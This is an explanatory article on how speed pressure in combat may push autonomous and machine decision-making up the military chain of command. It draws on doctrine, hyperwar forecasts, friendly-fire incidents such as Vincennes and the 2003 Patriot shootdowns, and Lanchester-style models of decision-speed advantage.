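# Speed pressure in autonomous combat and the rise of machine decisions through the chain of command

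## What does it mean for weapon autonomy to move up the chain of command?

Weapon autonomy is the capacity of a weapon to pick out and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Navies have used limited forms of it for decades, in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Much of the public argument has been about who chose the target in a single attack and who answers for a mistake, but autonomy could also move up the chain of command. This would happen if software took over decisions that captains, colonels and generals now make, such as which fights to start, where to send reserves and, in the extreme case, how far a war should go. If machines fight faster than people can follow, commanders will feel pressure to hand over these decisions, because a headquarters that waits for people to decide will fall behind the battle.

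### From a burning truck to a campaign

Armed forces divide decisions about war into levels, and a single attack can involve decisions at every level. In an invented example, a drone team spots twelve enemy trucks carrying fuel and shells by night to a brigade that holds a town. The pilot and the team leader have to decide whether the shapes on the screen are military trucks, which one to hit first, and whether to strike now or wait until the column reaches a bridge. They hit the lead truck, the escort fires back, and the fight ends within minutes. This is an engagement, a single exchange of force between opposing units or weapons.

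The drone team does not control what happens next. The wreck blocks the road. The defenders send a second column by another route, bring up anti-aircraft guns to protect it, and shell the wood they think the drones came from. On the attacking side, a battalion or brigade commander must now decide whether to send more drones, fire artillery at the stalled trucks, or assault the town before the shells reach it. The connected engagements that follow make up a battle. Engagements and battles together form what soldiers call the tactical level.

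A corps or theatre commander is responsible for a much larger area around the same road, and must judge whether cutting off this town's supplies serves the wider aim, such as recapturing a province, better than using the same drones and crews fifty kilometres to the north. A series of battles and other operations with one such aim is a campaign, and commanders at the operational level arrange battles into campaigns. The strategic level is above that, where a government decides what the war is for and how far it goes. It might have to decide, for instance, whether drones may cross a border to burn the depot where the trucks load.

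The boundaries between these levels are less clear than the names suggest. If the lead truck turns out to be a bus full of civilians, a head of government may be dealing with the two-person drone team's decision by morning. But the decisions still differ in kind. The drone team faces a narrow question and usually learns within seconds whether the strike worked, while the corps commander may never find out whether the northern road would have been the better choice.

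### What counts as autonomous

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, and much of the international debate has borrowed an American one, as *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* recounts. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "a human operator". The 2023 revision dropped the word "human", though its glossary still defines an operator as a person.

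The department distinguishes this from a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the final approach. The distinction depends on who picked the target and how specifically. Selecting a particular formation of enemy tanks is specific enough, but selecting a type of tank is not. Similarly, a drone that an operator sends against that column of trucks on that road is semi-autonomous, but the same drone is autonomous if the operator launches it with instructions to hit any military truck it finds before dawn, even if it ends up destroying the same truck.

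Writers on the subject usually describe the human role in terms of the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A combatant takes in the situation, makes sense of it, chooses, acts, and then begins again with the changed situation. Boyd is also associated with the theory that the side that completes this cycle faster gains an advantage. Husain (2021) points out in *AI is Shaping the Future of War* that small loops sit inside larger ones, and that the output of one becomes the input of another.

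A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" watches the machine act and can stop it. The American Security Project cites the Phalanx, a gun for the close defence of ships, as an example of the second arrangement when it runs in autonomous mode. The US Department of Defense calls such weapons "operator-supervised" and counts them as autonomous, though officials can obscure this when they offer "on the loop" as a reassurance. Its definition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. How well this safeguard works depends on whether the operator has time to notice that something is wrong.

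The US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. Its most senior officials review most new autonomous weapons. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases and crewed vessels against sudden attacks or large numbers of attacks at once. The exemption covers only weapons that target materiel, not people. The policy therefore already gives machines some latitude at the lowest level of the chain of command when a defense must act quickly.

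The directive offers little guidance on the levels above because it covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that advises a corps commander which of two roads to attack selects no target and fires nothing, so it falls outside the definition, no matter how many people die as a result of its advice. At these levels, the useful distinction is between decision support and delegated decisions. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which the American Security Project gives as an example of a human in the loop, is decision support because its software analysed drone footage to identify Islamic State fighters and passed the results to people. A commander delegates a decision when the software acts on its own conclusion, for instance by moving forty drones from the southern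 road to the northern one without a person's approval.

The line between decision support and delegation can blur in practice. Suppose the software recommends the northern road, the commander has ten seconds to object, and in a month of such recommendations the commander has never objected. Formally, this is decision support, but it differs from delegation only if the commander could have reached another conclusion in the time available, with the information on the screen.

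### Three claims that people tend to run together

The argument that speed drives autonomy upward contains three claims.

1. Decision time shrinks at the lowest level. Decision time is the interval between learning of a situation and the last moment at which a decision can still affect it. Faster sensors and weapons cut it until a crew that insists on approving each attack loses the exchange.
2. Fast engagements set off others. Each strike draws a reply, the replies come quickly too, and the battle as a whole begins to outrun the people in charge of it.
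3. Machine decisions therefore spread to higher levels. Human approvals above the fighting become the slowest step, and commanders get rid of the delay by delegating to software, first in battles and then in campaigns.

Each of these could be true without the next. A ship's gun may destroy a missile in seconds while the admiral still has as long as before to decide where the fleet should sail. A drone may strike a convoy's lead truck a second after detecting it, but the next convoy will still need hours to load and drive. In both cases the crew has much less time to decide, while the rest of the operation moves at the same pace as before.

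A brigade commander can respond to a faster battle without putting machines in command. The commander can set limits before the fighting starts, or give a captain an aim and let the captain choose the method. Armies call this second practice mission command, and it removes a layer of approval without any software. The brigade can also accept a slower pace and miss some opportunities. Anyone who argues that faster battles lead to machine command has to show that these alternatives lose, or that commanders will believe they lose. One attempt is an essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, on how human decision-makers might degrade the machine-speed systems that depend on them.

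The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a headquarters can adopt software for reasons that have little to do with fast weapons. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) attributes to American strategists the view that replacing people at senior command levels is becoming essential, and gives two reasons. The first is the speed of war, with battles shrinking from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. The second is the growth of sensor data, which would overwhelm a staff even in a slow war. An army might also buy planning software because it is short of staff officers or distrusts the ones it has. A machine that drafts campaign plans is therefore weak evidence for the argument from speed unless someone shows that speed was the reason for installing it.

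### Where the idea came from

In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an early essay on the subject in the US Army War College's quarterly, Adams (2001) argued that coming weapons would be too fast and too numerous for people to direct. Taken strictly, this is a forecast about the tactical level. But number is a separate problem from speed, and its effects extend further up the chain of command. A crew with ample time to approve one drone's strike may have no time to approve five hundred that arrive together. An officer who cannot direct each weapon individually has to set the purpose and limits of the whole group in advance.

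Herr (2015) argued in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* that forecasts that human performance will matter much less in combat have a poor record. He traced this expectation back to the 1960s and judged reports of human obsolescence exaggerated.

In "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company called SparkCognition, forecast autonomy well beyond the weapon. In the Second World War, "hyperwar" had referred to the conflict's global reach and its many simultaneous theatres. Husain and Allen use it to mean war that automated decision-making makes extremely fast, with a great many actions under way at once. They expect people to supply high-level inputs while machines plan, execute and adapt, taking thousands of individual decisions with no further human input.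 Planning is staff work, so this forecast covers the battle and probably much of the campaign.

Husain was more specific about the limits that year in an interview with Fifth Domain, published on the defence news site C4ISRNET. He said the decision loop would become so tight that keeping people in it would be almost impossible "in most places". Commanders could still supply intent while machines took over much of the conduct of the war. People would still decide whether to start hostilities. He also thought that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. This would leave people at the top of the chain of command and sometimes at the very bottom, with machines in between, which does not look much like autonomy spreading steadily upward from the weapon. He also warned that removing human control too early could compromise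 safety, while keeping too much could mean losing to a faster enemy.

By 2021 Husain was sketching what he called a strategic hyperwar AI. It would divide the battlefield into cells of space and time, compute the ratio of friendly to enemy strength in each, and search for the plan that inflicts the most loss for the least movement and damage. He wrote that no human commander could process thousands of such changing ratios. That is surely right, but it supports machine command only if the ratios are what a commander most needs to know, which the US Marine Corps doubts. Its manual *Warfighting*, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, states that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation". Husain also sells AI to armed forces, and his sketch is a proposed design, not a demonstrated result. In the same year Allen, in a talk summarised by NSI (2021),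 defined hyperwar more loosely as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technologies, a definition that would cover almost any modern war.

Chinese officers and military academics arrived at a similar idea, partly in response to the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, took the result as a sign that machines could handle problems as complex as those of war. Kania (2017), an American analyst who worked from Chinese-language sources, gives the fullest early account in English in *Battlefield Singularity*. She reports that some PLA thinkers expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point past which the human mind can no longer keep up with the tempo of combat. People would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part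 in each combat decision. Intelligent machines would become the main fighters, while humans remained planners, administrators and commanders.

Kania also found PLA interest in AI at the operational and even the strategic level, chiefly to assist commanders, but she cautions that the PLA had no settled theory. Its senior officers like to centralise decisions and often distrust subordinates, so they might welcome software that bypasses junior staff, or they might be just as reluctant to delegate to a machine. A later Japanese survey of the debate, by 飯田 (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (roughly, "The military impact of artificial intelligence as seen by the PLA"), describes a similar division of labour, in which unmanned systems do most of the fighting and people withdraw from the front to decide strategy and command campaigns. According to Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers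 of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Beijing has stressed that AI should not replace people in battlefield decisions. It is hard to establish how much of this has reached Chinese units, and Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, considers an accurate measure impossible.

The forecasts agree fairly well that machines will do the fighting at the lowest level of command, and that people at the highest level will still choose whether to go to war. They differ on the levels in between. Husain and Allen would have machines do the planning, whereas in the Chinese debate as 飯田 describes it, people keep command of the campaign.

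## How much time do people have to decide at each level of command?

For a crew under attack, decision time comes down to arithmetic. The crew detects a threat at some range, the threat closes at some speed, and the crew's own weapon needs time to respond. Whatever remains is the time a person has to decide:

decision time = (detection range ÷ closing speed) − weapon response time

Missiles that skim the sea are the standard case, because the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. A ship's radar can pick up such a missile only once it comes over the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of about

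4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The constant comes from geometry. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the line of sight reaches about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, so engineers treat the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, and in these units the constant works out at 4.12.

With the radar 20 metres up and the missile 5 metres above the waves, the horizon is about 28 km away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes about 28 seconds.

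These are times to impact, and the defence uses up part of them. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* gives the example of a missile at the speed of sound and a defensive system that takes 10 seconds to react. The missile comes 3.43 km closer before the ship can launch anything. If the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, an interceptor that averages 700 metres per second needs about 7 seconds to reach it. The slower missile reaches the 5 km mark 75 seconds after it appears, so the crew has about 58 seconds after allowing for the system's reaction and the interceptor's flight. For the faster missile, the crew has between 5 and 6 seconds, with no time for a second shot if the first misses. If eight missiles arrive together from different directions, a crew that takes them one by one has about 7 seconds for each of the slow ones and less than a second for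 each of the fast ones.

Placing radar higher can restore some of this time. Doubling the height of the mast adds only about 25 seconds against the slower missile, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of height. But a radar aircraft at 1,000 metres would detect the same missile almost 140 km away, nearly eight minutes before impact. A navy that wants people to approve each shot can therefore give them more time to decide, as long as the aircraft stays in the air and its data link works.

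### How long people take

Crews spend most of their time identifying the object and getting the answer to someone with the authority to fire. Even 28 seconds would be plenty if they only had to react. In laboratory tests, people press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, and a driver surprised by an obstacle usually needs a second or more to brake.

The crew of the frigate USS Stark had two minutes to respond to a missile attack in the Persian Gulf in May 1987. According to the naval history site Station HYPO, an Iraqi jet launched its first Exocet anti-ship missile from 22.5 nautical miles (42 km) away at 9:07 p.m. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. A minute later, the crew was hailing the jet by radio, and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons gave permission to put the Phalanx gun on standby. At 9:09 the lookout reported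 an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the weapons officer, and the Exocet hit seconds later.

Afterwards the United States revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf and stressed to captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They destroyed it with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard, as Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported.

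The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat roughly three minutes after the detection, about four minutes before the decision. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, said Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision as the aircraft came within ten miles.

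Rogers had permission to shoot at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he let it come about ten miles closer, which took around two minutes. He could give it little attention in that time because he was directing a gun battle against small boats and one of his two gun mounts had jammed. His display stayed on the boats, so he depended on his officers to tell him what was happening in the air.

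Rogers was given wrong information. Early on, an operator had picked up a single identification signal of a kind that Iranian F-14s used. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, but the crew kept the F-14 label. Near the end, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, while the ship's own recorded data showed it climbing. The officer who passed this report to Rogers could have checked it on his console, but later said he had to make a "split second recommendation". Time pressure made the error more likely but not inevitable, since the frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft non-hostile only seconds before Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

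The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, because an attacker could also have struck from the true altitude. He thought the crew would have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label.

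The disagreement bears on whether a machine would have done better. Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021), in *Algorithms of Armageddon*, argue that the speed of war often exceeds the brain's ability to make the right decision, and that commanders have made tragic errors because they lacked the right information at the right time. The Vincennes case partly fits this argument. The ship had the correct altitude, and if Crist was right, software that showed it to the captain might have saved the airliner. Handing the firing decision to a machine is a much larger step than giving the captain that kind of support, and the Aegis combat system, which controlled the ship's radar and missiles, could not tell one type of aircraft from another. Local US directives also required crews to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy until Crist ordered a correction, and a machine given the same instruction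 would have started with the same mistake.

### Why some defences fire by themselves

If a missile gets past a ship's interceptors, the Phalanx gun has only seconds to stop it. Phalanx is effective to roughly 1.5 km, which the slower missile in the worked case crosses in 5 seconds and the faster one in 1.5. In that time, the gun must find the target, aim and put enough rounds into its path. Having a person confirm each target would use up much or all of that time.

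Vehicle crews have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade flies at up to about 300 metres per second, so one fired from 100 metres away can arrive in about a third of a second, hardly longer than a person takes to press a button in a laboratory reaction test. Active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket and destroy or deflect it just before it hits, therefore have to act without waiting for the crew.

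Longer-range defences have automatic modes mainly because many threats can arrive at once. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a US warship's crew can switch on such a mode when missiles may come from several directions and leave people too little time to respond. Ousborne (1993), in the technical journal of a Johns Hopkins laboratory that advised the US Navy, called more automation "essential to shorten reaction time". Ousborne also wanted command features that would let officers direct and monitor the system under complicated rules of engagement.

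People still make a decision when they use an automatic mode, but they make it earlier. A captain may have minutes or hours to decide whether to switch it on, with a map of the area and a list of friendly flights, but must foresee what will come into range. This is much harder near an airfield than far out at sea, where very little resembles a missile flying a few metres above the waves at 300 metres per second. Scharre also notes that crews have rarely used these modes in conflict, so the case for them rests more on arithmetic than on a long combat record.

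### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures of a highly automated defence happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a personal history published by the think tank CNAS (2017). Its main purpose in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of 6 to 7 minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and 3 to 4 minutes for another. Crews had less time against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar and would have been aimed at the crews themselves.

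On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no answer, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

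The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and were far broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry also concluded that if the battery crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained the crew to fire early. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and decided that the crew had acted within its rules.

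Eleven days later a higher headquarters took part in the second mistake. According to Central Command's account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same error and concluded that it was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as saying that the staff "had to quickly launch". The extra layer of human approval therefore gave little protection. For it to help, the command centre would have needed an independent way to check the track and the time to use it.

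The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, traced part of the problem to a "largely automatic" operating protocol and to operators trained to trust the software. The panel thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but the campaign had nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. When friendly flights outnumber missiles by that much, even a very accurate classifier produces dangerous errors. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have faced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

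*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of which hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. Patriot's culture encouraged "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

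The incentives also gave a crew that was unsure and short of time reason to fire. The MIT slides point out that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot stopped at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. The panel still recommended more operator control, even though it expected Patriot to face harder conditions in future wars, with simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks.

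A person who supervises an automated defence also needs time to stop it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports the Navy's finding that the responsible watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The crew fired these missiles themselves, but the delay would matter at least as much on a ship whose weapons were firing automatically.

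Accidents are a biased sample of human performance, since investigators time decisions to the second mostly when something has gone wrong. Crews may often identify and authorise targets faster and more accurately than these cases suggest. But the cases show that crews can spend several minutes on steps that seem trivial.

### From the gun crew to the head of state

The time a crew has to respond to a drone depends on its place in the warning network. The propeller-driven attack drones that Russia has launched at Ukraine fly at about 50 metres per second. A gunner who first sees one 5 km away has 100 seconds before it arrives, while an air-defence headquarters that detects it 200 km away has more than an hour. Since 2025 Ukrainian crews have also chased such drones with cheap interceptor drones. If a crew is warned when the attacker is 30 km away and wants to meet it 10 km out, with an interceptor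 flying at 80 metres per second, it has about four and a half minutes to decide and launch. That is ample time for one drone, but several may reach the same town together. On some nights in 2025 Russia launched more than 500 drones and decoys, or about one a minute if they arrive over eight hours.

Above the crews, decisions usually concern things that move more slowly. Under US Army doctrine, a headquarters should spend no more than a third of the available time on its own plan and leave the rest to its subordinates. A brigade that receives orders 24 hours before an attack has about eight hours to plan it. A US air headquarters normally prepares its daily air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions, over about three days, but it can change the order at short notice. Seck recounts that on the night of the Gettysburg incident, commanders switched strike aircraft to defence because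 the Houthis responded unexpectedly quickly, and that the change surprised the cruiser's captain.

The table compares the time available for typical decisions. The calculated figures are illustrations based on the speeds and distances above, and the doctrinal figures are norms that a commander can shorten.

| Level | Typical decision | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop a rocket fired from 100 m | About 0.3 seconds | Calculation |
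| Ship's close-in gun | Fire at a missile within 1.5 km | 1.5 to 5 seconds | Calculation |
| Ship's missile crew | Launch at a sea-skimming missile | About 5 to 58 seconds | Calculation |
| Drone interceptor crew | Launch at an attack drone 30 km away | About 4.5 minutes | Calculation |
| Patriot crew | Fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile | About 1 minute | Ministry of Defence |
| Ship's captain | Fire at an unidentified aircraft | About 4 minutes' notice, under 1 minute for the final decision | US Department of Defense |
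| Brigade | Plan an attack ordered 24 hours ahead | About 8 hours | US Army planning rule |
| Air headquarters | Assign a day's aircraft to missions | About 3 days | US air tasking cycle |
| Head of state, slow crisis | Choose a response to missiles in Cuba, 1962 | 6 days | Historical record |
| Head of state, nuclear warning | Launch before enemy missiles land | Minutes | 80,000 Hours |

Generals usually have longer to decide than junior commanders because brigades and fuel convoys take hours to move. They lose that advantage when something fast needs their decision. For any single event, a senior commander has less time than a junior one, because the report has to travel up and the order has to travel back down. Rogers had four of the seven minutes his ship had, and an admiral ashore would have had fewer.

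Nuclear warning is the extreme case. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Officers must detect the launch, check that it is real and reach the head of state, and any order to fire back has to go out before the missiles land. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that decision makers have minutes. The alarm may also be false, and in 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged that one was. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days after learning of the Soviet missiles.

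Part of this deadline comes from policy. Scharre notes that the United States and Russia have both built arsenals that should be able to retaliate after a first strike, but that a large attack could still leave the victim at a severe disadvantage. This gives leaders a reason to launch on warning, before their missiles are destroyed in their silos. A leader who is prepared to absorb the attack first has longer to decide, but risks losing those missiles. Scharre sees a legitimate case for automation here too, to detect launches and process the information faster so that the leader has more of the half hour to think.

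## When does deciding faster win a fight?

The usual case for speed comes from John Boyd, who originated the observe-orient-decide-act loop. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefing slides, Boyd started from air combat. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it, so that its pilot could choose when to fight. From this he drew the general rule that a force should decide and act at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better still, get "inside" the opponent's loop.

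Suppose an artillery battery needs ten minutes to locate an enemy gun, aim and fire. The gun shoots and drives away after six minutes, so the battery's shells land in an empty field. The battery finds the gun again and is late again. Each decision may suit the situation the crew saw, but that situation has passed by the time they act. The gun only has to leave before the ten minutes are up, so leaving after six seconds instead of six minutes would make it no safer from this battery.

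Boyd expected that the commanders of such a force would not only waste shells but also lose the ability to form an accurate picture of events, and would overreact to some threats and underreact to others. Richards (2018) quotes a summary of the idea as changing the situation faster than the opponent can comprehend it. One of Boyd's examples was the German attack on France in 1940. At Sedan that May, French commanders spent the night preparing a counterattack that began only the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing the Meuse. Boyd also cited American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s over Korea, and Israel's 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe. None of these cases isolates the effect of speed, since the Israelis also had surprise and many of the American pilots had fought in the Second World War.

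Critics also doubt that a large force has a single loop to get inside. If a division planned for 12 hours and then fought for 24, each loop would take 36 hours, but divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster because their staffs observed, planned and acted at the same time. It is easier to test the narrower claim that the side that decides sooner shoots sooner and gains from it.

### What a two-minute lead is worth

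In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of aimed fire between two forces:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

A and B are the numbers of units still fighting on each side, and dA/dt and dB/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. The effectiveness a is the number of B's units that each A unit removes per minute, and b is the same for B. Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. The equations imply that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, so the side with the larger product of its effectiveness and the square of its numbers wins.

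If two forces of 100 units open fire together, and each unit removes 0.1 enemy units a minute, both forces shrink at the same rate. Each has about 37 units left after ten minutes and 10 after 23 minutes, and they destroy each other.

Now suppose that one side fires two minutes earlier. It destroys 100 × 0.1 × 2 = 20 units before the other side replies, so the fight continues at 100 against 80. When the late side is gone, the early side has √(100² − 80²) = 60 units left. Without the early start, both sides would have been destroyed. The early side keeps so much of its force because the 20 units it destroyed at the start can't shoot at it for the rest of the fight.

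The result makes the advantage look larger than it is, because the forces are otherwise exactly equal and any small edge decides the outcome. If the late side starts with more than 120 units, it wins despite the delay.

### Robert Work's question

In May 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' "Terminators" proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, 2018).

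The same example gives a rough answer. Let r be the early side's effectiveness as a fraction of its rival's. In its two free minutes it removes 20r units instead of 20, and it wins if

r × 100² > (100 − 20r)²

The early side wins when r is above about 0.73. At 75 per cent of its rival's effectiveness, it wins with 19 units left, but at 70 per cent it loses and the slower side keeps 20. A machine could therefore waste a quarter of its shots on wrecks and empty vehicles and still win, but it would lose if it wasted three in ten.

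The trade depends on the size of the lead. The table applies the same calculation to other delays.

| Lead | Late side's units when it replies, if equally effective | Early side's survivors, if equally effective | Effectiveness the early side needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 98 | 18 | 97% |
| 30 seconds | 95 | 31 | 91% |
| 1 minute | 90 | 44 | 84% |
| 2 minutes | 80 | 60 | 73% |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 87 | 54% |

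A machine that saves ten seconds has to judge almost as well as the people it replaces. Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019) describes a very fast recognition system that identified objects correctly only 58 per cent of the time. If that accuracy reduced the machine's effectiveness to 58 per cent, it would need a lead of just over four minutes. The accuracy figure is too old to be a guide to current systems, but the same calculation works for any measured accuracy.

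A lead in decision time matters more the faster the two sides destroy each other. If each unit destroys only 0.01 enemy units a minute, as it might when both sides shoot badly, a two-minute lead makes up for being about 4 per cent less effective. Each second of lead matters most when weapons rarely miss and one hit is enough to destroy a target.

A machine may also be faster at every shot, not just the first. Its effectiveness is the number of shots per minute multiplied by the chance that each shot destroys a target. Two shots a minute with a 5 per cent chance each are as effective as one shot a minute with a 10 per cent chance, as long as the ammunition lasts.

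These calculations treat a bad decision as a wasted shot, which often understates the harm. In 2003, for example, Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft. Peter Roberts, then director of military sciences at the think tank RUSI, said in RUSI's *Autonomous weapons* that people who accept that humans decide badly should expect AI to do so too, "just faster". According to Breaking Defense (2017), Work wanted testing to show that machines would reliably do what their makers expected, and he ruled out weapons that decide for themselves what target to hit. He did not conclude that the United States should copy a rival's bad machines.

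### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that effectiveness never changes, that every unit can see every enemy, and that nobody has cover or reserves. Relaxing these assumptions usually makes the lead less valuable.

The value of deciding faster depends most on visibility. When soldiers cannot see individual targets and fire into an area, their shots hit less often as the enemy thins out. In Lanchester's second model, which covers this case, a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. With the same starting loss rates as before, a two-minute lead leaves the early side with 18 survivors instead of 60.

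Hiding can also matter more than numbers. In War on the Rocks' *From Deception to Attrition*, Dumitru Minzarari, a former Moldovan military officer, imagines 30 units fighting 100. To outlast the larger force, the 30 must destroy more than three enemies for each unit they lose. In Lanchester's aimed-fire model, they can do this if they are about 11 times as effective as the enemy, or if they hide so well that the enemy's effectiveness falls to about an eleventh of theirs. Minzarari sees this as an argument for fast AI, because quick decisions and movement help a force stay hidden while exposing its opponent. But a unit that opens fire early may give away its position, in which case waiting hides it better.

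Enemy reserves can reverse the result. If the 60 survivors of the two-minute example then meet 70 fresh enemy units, they lose, and 36 enemy units survive.

### Models that include the decision cycle

A head start represents Boyd's theory only crudely, because in the theory both sides keep observing and deciding throughout the fight. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) combines Lanchester's equations with the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of how oscillators synchronise. Each decision-maker's loop is like a hand moving round a clock face. Every hand has its own natural speed, colleagues pull one another's hands into line, and each side tries to keep its hands a chosen angle ahead of the enemy's.

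The model then multiplies three terms to get a side's effectiveness:

effectiveness = κ × O × (1 + sin Δ) ÷ 2

Here κ is the physical power of the weapons, O measures from 0 to 1 how closely the side's own decision-makers are in step, and Δ is the angle by which the side leads its enemy. A side's weapons have no effect when it lags by a quarter-turn, half their possible effect when it is level with its enemy, and their full effect when it leads by a quarter-turn. Because the advantage of being ahead is built into the model, the model cannot confirm that Boyd was right, but it can show what a force gives up in pursuing a lead.

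In the first scenario, each side has 2,100 fighting units and 21 decision-makers, with equally powerful weapons. Blue is a strict hierarchy, while Red is a looser network with more connections and slightly faster members on average. When both sides try to stay a quarter-turn ahead, the lead keeps passing between them. Red still wins that run because it gets ahead first and does enough early damage, much as the early side does in the two-minute example.

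Ahern and colleagues then made each side try harder to get ahead as its losses mounted. In one run, Red focused so heavily on outpacing Blue's decisions that its own members fell out of sync with one another, and its effectiveness collapsed.

In another scenario, each side has 13,750 units. Red concentrates its force in five groups of 2,750, while Blue has only 500 units facing each group and spreads the rest over a network behind them. Blue can win with slightly weaker weapons if its decision-makers coordinate well enough to bring the reserves forward in time. Too much coordination makes Blue inward-looking and slow to respond to Red. Letting the reserves move faster does not greatly widen the range of conditions in which Blue wins. A force that can keep making its weapons deadlier eventually beats a more agile one.

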